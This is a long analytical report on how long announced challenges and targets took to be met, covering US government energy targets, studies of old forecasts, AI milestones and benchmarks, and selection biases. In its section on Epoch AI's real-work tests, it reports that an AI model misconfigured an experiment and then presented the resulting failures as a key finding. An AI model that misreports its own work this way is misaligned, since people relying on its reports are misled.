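Most fusion research has used magnets instead of lasers to hold the hot fuel. In 1976 government planners suggested that a demonstration plant could put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000, provided that a series of test machines were built on time. Congress wrote the date into law in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for a plant "before the end of the twentieth century". The Act came just as the energy crisis was ending. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the government never implemented the Act's provisions, and fusion budgets fell. GAO (1983) found that funding limits had kept the Department of Energy from sending Congress the management plan the law required.

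Nobody has built the plant, and magnetic fusion has not passed the earlier milestone of releasing more energy than goes into heating the fuel. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a Commonwealth Fusion Systems blog post, Shankland (2026) expects the company's SPARC machine to be the next to pass it, after the Livermore laser. The company is promoting its own machine, so its confidence is weak evidence about the date.

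A survival curve should include the 1980 fusion target as an open case of 46 years. But that duration is weak evidence of how long fusion takes when a government funds the plan it has announced, because the government did not fund this one. The planners' date depended on that funding, and it stayed in the law after the funding was withdrawn.

### Cellulosic biofuel

In 2007, Congress set a yearly schedule for renewable fuel that was to reach 36 billion gallons in 2022, of which 16 billion had to be cellulosic. Ordinary ethanol is made from maize starch, while cellulosic fuel is made from the tougher parts of plants, such as stalks, straw and wood, which don't compete with food. Chemists had long known how to break cellulose down into sugar, but when Congress set the schedule, no company was doing it cheaply on a large scale.

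Production stayed far below the targets in the law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, set the 2022 cellulosic requirement at 0.63 billion gallons, about 4 percent of what Congress had specified (*Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022*, EPA, 2022). Most of the fuel that counted was gas from landfills and other waste, not the liquid fuel the law's supporters intended. For 2024 the agency projected 1.09 billion gallons, then lowered that requirement too when producers fell short (EPA, 2025). The cellulosic shortfall also reduced the programme's total volume, which had missed its target every year since 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

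EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022), published that July, changed the legal targets for 2021 and 2022, even though 2021 was already over. Anyone coding the Renewable Fuel Standard from the current rules could easily mark it as a success, so a dataset should use the targets announced in 2007.

The law relied on guaranteed demand to bring the technology into existence. The guarantee was weak because the agency could waive the requirement whenever too little fuel was available, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* describes. Investors considering a new plant had reason to expect that the government would cut the target if the industry as a whole struggled. It is hard to say whether a firmer law would have produced much more fuel or just much higher costs for drivers.

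### The 80-mile-per-gallon car

In September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Its best-known goal was to develop, by 2004, a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of existing models, or about 80 miles per gallon. The car was to be no worse than existing models in size, performance, safety or price. The partnership had two other goals, one of them to improve American manufacturing, but these were hard to measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*. Public debate therefore focused on fuel economy.

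The partners planned to choose their technologies by 1997, show concept cars by 2000 and have production prototypes by 2004, and Access Magazine reported in 2001 that they had kept to this schedule. The concept cars, all diesel-electric hybrids, achieved 70 to 80 miles per gallon. In August 2001, however, the National Research Council concluded that an affordable version was unlikely by 2004. DieselNet's *NRC issues 7th independent review of the PNGV program* (2001) puts government spending up to then at $814 million. In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with a programme for hydrogen cars.

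The interim milestones were misleading because they tested mileage, where progress was good, and did not require the prototypes to sell at the price of an ordinary saloon. Engineers could reach the mileage with lightweight materials and two power sources, but these were expensive.

By the late 2010s, about 25 years after the announcement, carmakers were selling electric family cars with official ratings well above 100 miles per gallon equivalent. These ratings count only the electricity that goes into the car, not the fuel a power station burns to make it, and early models cost more than comparable petrol cars. The target is therefore best recorded as open when the programme ended, with a note that a different technology later met some of its terms.

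### What separates the early from the late

The results could depend on whether the main science was settled when the target was announced, whether funding matched the plan, and whether a steady trend led towards the goal.

| Target | Science settled? | Money matched the plan? | Steady trend? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | yes | yes | partly, through a series of test flights | 5 months early |
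| Human genome | yes | yes | yes, cost per letter | 2.7 years early |
| Solar power | yes | yes, mostly from industry | yes, cost per kilowatt-hour | 3 years early |
| Ignition | no | yes | no | 10 years late |
| Fusion plant | no | no | yes, until the 1990s | open |
| Cellulosic biofuel | in the laboratory only | unclear | no, almost no production to measure | open |
| 80-mpg car | yes, but not at an ordinary price | probably | for mileage but not for price | abandoned |

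The first column separates the cases best. Apollo, the genome project and SunShot all began with a working method that had to be scaled up or made cheaper. The ignition campaign began with one that worked only in simulations. Without a proven method, funding was not enough to achieve ignition on time, though another decade of spending did achieve it. In 2022 the government was spending $580 million a year on this kind of fusion for weapons work.

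With seven cases and three explanations, though, almost any pattern can be made to fit, and it is easy to call the science "settled" once a project has succeeded. What experts said beforehand is a fairer test. Outside scientists doubted the ignition date in 2005 and again in 2010, and were right both times. But NHGRI recalls that many scientists in 1990 were deeply sceptical of the genome project, which finished early. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that planned it, said in 2003 that in 1988 the planners had not been sure that even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. Expert doubt was somewhat useful as a warning, but it would have wrongly predicted that the genome project, one of the three successes, would fail.

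### How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Targets like these are famous partly because of how they turned out, so three successes in seven is not a usable hit rate. Studies of old forecasts can give a better one because they start from a list written in advance.

The most useful study is Albright (2002), in which eight experts judged 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that later reviewed the study, found the method reasonable enough that it did not redo the scoring. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to long, sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in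 computing that were already visible in 1967. These results support the third column of the table above with a much larger set of cases, although all 100 came from one book by two people.

Forecasts of military technology did better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* scored predictions made in the 1990s for 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76, with forecasts of information technology again more accurate than those of physical technology. Part of the higher accuracy may come from lenient scoring. The study also reports that 89 percent of the forecasts named directions of research that "materialized or remain promising", and a direction can remain promising for decades without materializing, as fusion has.

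Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for systematic studies of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with similar weaknesses. Old forecasts are often vague and rarely come with a probability, so a scorer has to decide what the forecaster meant. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but Open Philanthropy found those results hard to learn from too.

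*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts from government documents came true about as often as others. Forecasters overestimated the time needed as often as they underestimated it, contrary to the common complaint that technologists are always too optimistic. But the size of the errors also matters. SunShot beat its date by three years and could have beaten it by ten at most, whereas the 1980 fusion plant is already 26 years overdue.

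## Challenges set for artificial intelligence

Albright found that forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts in other fields, but the best-known early forecasts about machine intelligence missed their date by decades. On 14 November 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

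- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem
- a computer would compose music that critics thought had real artistic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them

Only the chess prediction had a clear test, and it came true in May 1997, after thirty-nine and a half years. The date for the theorem prediction depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996, after 39 years, a program by the American computer scientist William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in logic from the 1930s that few people outside the field knew. The safer date is May 2026, after 68 years, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nobody can date the music prediction, because Simon and Newell did not say who would judge the music.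 The psychology prediction failed, since most psychologists still state their theories in words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech.

Simon and Newell also expected that in "a visible future" computers would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that, about 60 years later, computers were still some distance from this. Simon and Newell set no deadline for this prediction, so it can't be counted as overdue.

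### Chess and Go

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to defeat a reigning world chess champion (Peterson, 1997). There were smaller prizes for intermediate levels. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a program reached master level in the early 1980s, and in 1989 five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon won $10,000 for Deep Thought, the first machine at international master level. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, three of Deep Blue's creators shared the main prize, 17 years after Fredkin's offer.

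Like the Riemann hypothesis, the chess challenge has three possible start dates. It took 39 years from Simon's speech, 17 from Fredkin's offer and 9 from 1988, when the computer scientist Raj Reddy put a world-champion chess machine on a list of grand challenges. Sources also get these dates wrong. For example, a recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page places the speech in 1956. Its author laughed at Simon's ten-year prediction at the time, because "I knew too much about chess", and the prediction did turn out to be wrong.

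Deep Blue also won in a way Simon and Newell had not expected. Their programs imitated human problem-solving, whereas Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second.

Go was much harder for computers because it has far more possible moves and it is difficult to judge who is ahead. In the mid-1980s Ing Chang-ki, a Taiwanese industrialist, offered more than $1 million for a program that could beat a strong young player on equal terms. The offer expired in 2000 with nobody close to winning it. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, each making up for roughly one amateur rank. According to computer-go.info, a record of matches between people and programs, a leading program called HandTalk beat two of three young trainee professionals in 1995 with a 13-stone start. In 1998 a far weaker amateur, who had studied its mistakes over many games, gave it 20 stones and won.

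By March 2012 a Go program could beat a top professional when given a four-stone handicap. Progress then seemed to nearly stop. In March 2015 the professional Chikun Cho lost to one program that had four stones and beat another that had three. But in October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 with no handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Google DeepMind calls this "a decade ahead of its time", though the rate of progress from 2012 to 2015 suggested an even longer wait.

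A dataset should record the Ing Prize as unsolved when it ended after about 15 years if it tracks the prize, or as solved after about 30 years if it tracks the goal. The solution date could be 2015 instead of 2016, because AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, a professional, probably met the prize's terms. Go programs still had weaknesses that people could exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a very strong program, in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered.

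### Proteins and pronouns

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the sequence since at least the 1970s. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and teams try to predict the shapes. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction places close to its true position. Moult considered a score of about 90 comparable in accuracy to laboratory methods.

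In CASP, a contest to predict protein structures, the best teams' typical scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 out of 100 or below for most of the decade to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold approached 60 on these proteins in 2018. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 across all the proteins, and the organisers declared the problem largely solved for single proteins, 26 years after the first contest.

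Each round of CASP ranks entries against each other, so every round had a leader. It can be treated as a threshold challenge only because the organisers used the same kind of measurement for 25 years, though in 1994 they had not set a score of 90 as the target. Predicting how several proteins fit together, or how they move, remained harder than predicting the structure of a single protein.

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test than conversation, where a program can get by on evasions. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find such questions easy, and Levesque expected a program to need common sense to answer them. Nuance, a speech-software company, offered $25,000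 for a score of 90 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the best entry in the only contest, held in July 2016, scored 58 percent.

Nuance withdrew the prize for the Winograd Schema Challenge after the 2016 contest. In 2019, eight years after Hector Levesque proposed the challenge, language models passed 90 percent on the standard questions, after extra training on thousands of similar ones. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had run the 2016 contest, later accepted that the models had defeated the challenge. They and many others doubted that this showed common sense, the broader ability Levesque had meant the test to indicate.

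### Reddy's list of 1988

Most of the challenges above are famous, which biases any average of how long they took to solve. Reddy's presidential address to AAAI, the American association for AI research, provides a list of six goals fixed in advance (*Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy, 1988). Reddy scored some of them again in a later lecture, *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019).

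| Goal in 1988 | Reddy in 2019 | Status in December 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-champion chess machine | done in 1996 | solved, 1997 | 9 years |
| Car that avoids accidents | done in 2005 | partly solved, by driverless taxis in some cities from 2020 | 32 years |
| Learning from a textbook, and from watching someone assemble an appliance | textbook exam done in 2019 | textbook part solved by 2023, appliance part apparently open | over 38 years |
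| Telephone that translates speech | still to do | solved for some major languages, 2024 | 35 years |
| Major mathematical discovery by computer | not mentioned | solved, 2026 | 38 years |
| Machines that reproduce themselves | still to do | open | over 38 years |

Reddy scored some of the challenges generously. Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost that match. The 1988 driving goal was to prevent most road accidents, but the car that finished DARPA's desert race in 2005 could not drive in traffic. Reddy had also asked in 1988 for a program that could read a chapter of a first-year college textbook and answer the questions at the end. The result he counted came from Aristo, an Allen Institute for AI system that answered over 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds, leaving out questions with diagrams. Language models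 could meet the original goal by 2023 at the latest.

Aristo scored 58 percent with methods that searched a body of text for matching facts. Its score rose slowly, to 72 percent with the addition of hand-designed reasoning modules and then to 91 percent with the addition of large language models.

Reddy's 1988 goal was a phone that lets speakers of two languages talk to each other. In 2019 he raised the standard to speech translation among the top 100 languages with less than 5 percent error. Samsung began selling phones that met the 1988 goal in January 2024, for 13 languages. Nobody seems to have met the 2019 standard. A dataset should keep the 1988 wording and enter the 2019 version as a new challenge.

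Reddy's 2019 slides omit mathematical discovery from both the finished and the unfinished goals, so a list based on them would miss a case that was solved seven years later. In *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, Mani (2021) similarly singles out chess as quickly solved and self-replicating systems as needing more breakthroughs.

Half of the six goals had been reached after 31 years by Reddy's dates, and after 35 by the stricter dates in the table. Both figures are far longer than the wait for chess, the goal on the list that most people remember. But three of the six stricter dates fall between 2020 and 2026, so a forecast made from the list in 2019 would have been based on only one solved goal and would probably have been too pessimistic.

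### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2019 a group of researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Under the rules, the program would receive the problems in a formal language and return proofs that a computer could check. It would have the same time as the human contestants and no internet access. Its developers also had to publish the code before the exam.

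In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, within the official time limit. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100 percent.

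AI met the challenge's headline goal in six years, but the 2025 results did not satisfy its exact terms, because both winning systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and neither was public. We would count the challenge as solved in 2025. The rule requiring formal proofs was meant to make grading reliable, and Olympiad graders or former medallists had marked the prose proofs. The rule requiring published code concerns fairness and openness, and has little to do with AI's abilities. Still, a forecaster who had bet in 2019 on the exact terms could fairly have refused to pay in 2025.

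### FrontierMath and the ARC Prize

Newer challenges are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. It contains several hundred original problems that can take specialists hours or days and whose answers a computer can check. At first, the best models solved under 2 percent. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, the best models reached 94 percent by September 2026.

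OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. The challenge took about 1.8 years to solve if 90 percent counts as solved, but Epoch AI never set a threshold. If matching human performance counts instead, the time could be much shorter. In early 2025, Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours to work on a sample of 23 problems. The average team solved 19 percent, and a small OpenAI model solved 22 percent.

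The ARC tests went through three versions, which makes them the best case for comparing how long challenges take to be solved. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, published the first in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), models took four years to go from 0 to 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within a cost limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

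ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its yearly contest offers a grand prize for scoring 85 percent, but entrants must publish their code and use limited computing power. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year and that the best scored 24 percent at $0.20 a task, so nobody won the grand prize. Commercial models without these limits had reached 89 percent by June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The benchmark therefore counts as solved and the 2025 contest as failed, though the contest used a separate set of hidden questions.

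ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) found that people could solve all of them while the best models scored below 1 percent. The best score was 8 percent on 9 July, 30 percent on 24 July and nearly 100 percent on 2 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

That last score depends on the software around the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own set-up, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize still thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage the games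 under the standard conditions. A dataset with strict criteria would therefore still have listed ARC-AGI-3 as unsolved in September.

The foundation also compared how many moves people and the model needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who failed makes human performance look better, just as leaving out unsolved challenges makes challenges look easier. Even so, with OpenAI's set-up the model needed fewer moves than the human median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

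### Whether the waits have shortened

In the 2021 paper *Dynabench*, Douwe Kiela and colleagues found that models took decades to pass the human score on older popular benchmarks but only a few years on newer ones. The table lists some of those benchmarks alongside the challenges above, in order of announcement.

| Challenge | Mark to reach | Announced | Reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Fredkin Prize | beat the world champion | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
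| Go, Ing Prize | beat a strong young player on equal terms | mid-1980s | 2015 | about 30 |
| Protein structures, CASP | laboratory accuracy | 1994 | 2020 | 26 |
| ImageNet, labelling photographs | error rate of one trained person | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
| Winograd schemas | 90% | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | human score | June 2016 | January 2018 | 1.6 |
| GLUE, language tasks | human score | April 2018 | mid-2019 | 1.2 |
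| Mathematical Olympiad | gold medal | 2019 | July 2025 | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 85% | November 2019 | December 2024 | 5 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | estimated expert score | September 2020 | December 2023 | 3.3 |
| GPQA, graduate science questions | specialists' average | November 2023 | September 2024 | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath | 90%, our choice | November 2024 | by September 2026 | 1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85% | March 2025 | by June 2026 | 1.2 |
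| ARC-AGI-3 | human efficiency | March 2026 | September 2026 | 0.4 |

The median time to solution is 17 years for the five challenges announced before 2016 and 1.6 years for the nine announced since. Much of that drop arises because the table includes only solved challenges. One announced in March 2026, for example, can appear only if it was solved in less than nine months. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, is missing because it was still unsolved 20 months later, when the best score in OpenAI's comparison was 65 percent. The kind of challenge has also changed. Beating a world champion was a distant goal when Fredkin named it, whereas benchmark designers usually aim just beyond what current models can do.

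The ARC series avoids some of these problems. Chollet helped design all three versions to be easy for people and hard for the models of the day. The waits were 5 years for the first version, at most 1.2 years for the second and 5 months for the third. Scores on the third version started near zero, and within one summer models reached a mark that had taken five years on the first. This is decent evidence that waits for this type of test have shortened, although it comes from only three cases in one family, and AI companies gave the later versions much more attention.

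### Questions the models may have seen

A high score means less if the model's training data included the questions or close copies of them. The CASP organisers prevent this by using unpublished proteins, and the Olympiad does so by setting new problems every year, so their results are among the least likely in the table to be inflated in this way.

FrontierMath results are harder to interpret because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept some back and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the rest. Access doesn't explain most of the progress, since Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, Anthropic, scored 87.8 percent on Tier 4. Similarly, o3's 2024 ARC score is harder to compare with those of models that had not seen the format, because OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the public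 puzzles exist for that purpose.

The clearest measurement of how prior exposure to test material affects scores comes from computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it. Because the model might have read about those flaws, the company built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop is only an upper limit on the effect of exposure. Even so, a dataset based on the 100 percent score would have listed the skill as solved far too early.

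### High scores and real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its own staff do. In the first attempt, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In a larger round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

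In that round, staff graded the output against the standards they apply to human employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They warn that the models may have met the easier criteria, so 65 percent doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

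Epoch published another round on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. On the same day, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

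Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are for work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. The October results are consistent with the point about grading, since the models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

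The test covers only about a dozen tasks at one small organisation, and some of its criteria, such as matching Epoch's chart style, reflect the organisation's preferences as much as general skill. The best average rose from 65 to about 82 percent in less than a month, a large gain if the tasks and grading stayed the same.

Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, it could go on reporting that no model meets the standard on any task while staff hand over more of their work to models. To measure how long each task remains unsolved, Epoch would need to keep such tasks on the list and record the date when a model first passed each one.

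## What the cases share and how selection distorts them

In the cases so far, the typical time to a solution ranges from under two years for recent AI benchmarks to about a century for famous conjectures. The table compares the main groups.

| Group | Challenges | Share solved or won | Typical wait | What mostly sets the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous single-goal prizes (longitude, Orteig, two Kremer prizes, Sikorsky) | 5 | 100% | 18 years | the goal, and when someone found a workable approach |
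| Finished XPRIZE competitions | 27 | 81% | 5 years | XPRIZE's schedule |
| Finished DARPA contests | 10 | 80% | 2 years | DARPA's schedule |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia, 2012 | 144 | 42% | 69 to 117 years | difficulty, and how many people try |
| Hilbert's problems | 23 | 39–74% | over 50 years | difficulty, and how one reads the question |
| Clay Institute problems | 7 | 43% | over 26 years | difficulty, and since 2026 AI |
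| Erdős problems, August 2026 | 1,217 | 46% | perhaps 60 years | attention as much as difficulty |
| Dated US government targets | 7 | 57% | 26 years | whether the science was settled |
| Reddy's AI goals of 1988 | 6 | 67% | 35 years | general progress in computing |
| AI benchmarks and contests since 2016 | 9 | 100% | 1.6 years | how far beyond current models the designers aim |

We can compare only some of these figures. The four mathematical rows are the most comparable because their goals have no closing date and they include unsolved problems. To compare them, we can estimate a yearly solution rate for each, as for the five invented challenges. At the end of August 2026, that rate was about 0.6 percent for the Clay problems, 0.4 to 1.0 percent for Hilbert's, 0.6 to 1.0 percent for Wikipedia's conjectures and roughly 1.2 percent for Erdős's. By early December, the Clay rate had risen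 to 1.9 percent.

The XPRIZE and DARPA rows both measure how long contests lasted, so they can be compared with each other but not with Hilbert's. The government median of 26 years includes the three targets that nobody reached on their original terms, and without them it would be about 10 years. The two rows at 100 percent contain only challenges that somebody solved, so their waits are probably underestimates.

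### How goals get onto a list

Sponsors pick goals that they expect someone to reach fairly soon, which makes waits for prizes shorter than waits for technical goals in general. XPRIZE's founder was explicit about it. Diamandis (2009), in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, gives a target of three to eight years. If a team wins sooner, the prize was probably too easy, and after eight years most people lose interest. Many people thought the Ansari prize should require reaching orbit, but that takes about 50 times as much energy as a suborbital flight, and Diamandis thinks nobody might ever have won the harder version. So the eight-year wait for the Ansari prize partly reflects where its founder set the bar. (He wrote the rule five years after that win, so the upper limit may come from the Ansari prize itself.)

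Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors, now gives similar advice in *Prize Competitions*, recommending a goal that is "reachable within a given timeframe". Sponsors can misjudge this. When the Google Lunar prize closed, XPRIZE said it "did expect a winner by now", as Jenkins (2018) reported in *Google Wanted to Give Away $30 Million for Landing on the Moon*.

Selection has the opposite effect on conjectures, making them look slower to solve. A conjecture becomes famous partly by resisting proof, as the Clay problems had before they were chosen. The half-lives of 69 and 117 years for Wikipedia's conjectures therefore describe problems that had mostly proved hard before anyone listed them. A typical new conjecture should be solved sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

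A problem can also stay open for a long time because people neglected it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao thinks that when an AI model settles an Erdős problem after 50 years, the likelier explanation is that nobody had really tried. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, agrees about many of the early AI solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that these problems were obscure until the website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward adaptations of well-known techniques. They make an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians had published numerous papers.

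Lists compiled afterwards depend on what people remember. People forget old problems that nobody solved, which makes waits look shorter. They also forget small problems that somebody solved quickly, which makes waits look longer. Hilbert's third problem would have been forgotten this way if Hilbert hadn't posed it. Bergal adds that very recent solutions are easier to remember, which will affect any list made in 2027.

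Missing quick solutions are probably a larger problem than missing failures for conjectures, and the reverse is probably true for prizes. NASA's *Challenge Winners* page lists five Centennial Challenges that no one won, including Strong Tether (2005–2011) and Night Rover (2013–2014). The AI Impacts list includes none of them, and its only NASA entry is the Green Flight Challenge, which a team won.

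### End dates and finish lines

A closing date makes hard goals look quicker to reach than they are. Suppose every prize in a group has a goal with a half-life of ten years and expires after five. Teams would win about 29 percent of the prizes, and half of those wins would come within 2.3 years. Someone who looked only at the winners would think such goals take about two years. Easy goals can look slower than they are, because teams may have to wait for the organiser's scheduled final, as they did for Carbon Removal.

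This affects a large share of modern prizes. Sponsors more commonly pay the best entry at a final deadline than the first to hit a target, according to *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Kudymowa and colleagues write that deadlines appeal to sponsors partly because the goal can be vaguer, whereas a prize for the first team to reach an objective needs a very clear specification.

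Vague or changing definitions of success can make a measured wait too short or too long. The Human Genome Project's definition of "finished" made its completion date 19 years earlier, while Reddy's revised standard for speech translation reopened a goal whose 1988 version phones have since met. The number of problems counted as solved can also depend on how they are interpreted. Google DeepMind reported nine solutions from its May 2026 attempt on the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that DeepMind's system had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two are still open.

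DeepMind's January attempt, which produced 13 results from 700 problems, has a similar difficulty. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading those figures as a success rate, partly because nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" on Bloom's website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. When that search misses a solution, the recorded wait is too long.

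Even an organiser's own labels can mislead readers about whether a prize was won. XPRIZE's *News + Content Team Portal* marks past prizes as "Awarded" or "Concluded". It uses "Concluded" for Feed the Next Billion and Rapid Reskilling, which nobody won, but also for the Digital Learning Challenge, for which XPRIZE elsewhere names a grand prize winner.

### Why a mixed list slows down

A list of problems can mislead even if it is complete. Suppose that 90 percent of new problems are easy, with a half-life of 5 years, and the other 10 percent are hard, with a half-life of 200 years. If the solution rates are constant, mathematicians solve about 13 percent of the open easy problems and 0.35 percent of the open hard ones each year.

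After 50 years, the easy problems have been through ten half-lives, so 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.09 percent, of the original list is easy and still open. The hard problems have been through only a quarter of a half-life, so 0.1 × (1/2)^0.25, or 8.4 percent, of the original list is hard and still open. Hard problems therefore make up about 99 percent of those still open, up from a tenth of the list at the start.

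| Age of the list in years | Share still open | Hard problems as a share of those open | Chance that an open problem is solved in the next year | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 11.7% | 6 years |
| 10 | 32% | 30% | 9.2% | 9 years |
| 20 | 15% | 62% | 5.1% | 64 years |
| 30 | 10% | 87% | 2.0% | 158 years |
| 50 | 8.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 197 years |
| 100 | 7.1% | nearly 100% | 0.35% | 200 years |

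The solution rate for the whole list falls by a factor of more than 20 over 50 years, although no problem has become harder. Statisticians know this pattern from studies of mortality. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) point out in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that in a group of people, animals or machines, the individuals at highest risk tend to die or leave first. Released prisoners, for example, reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been free, but this alone doesn't show that any one person's risk has fallen.

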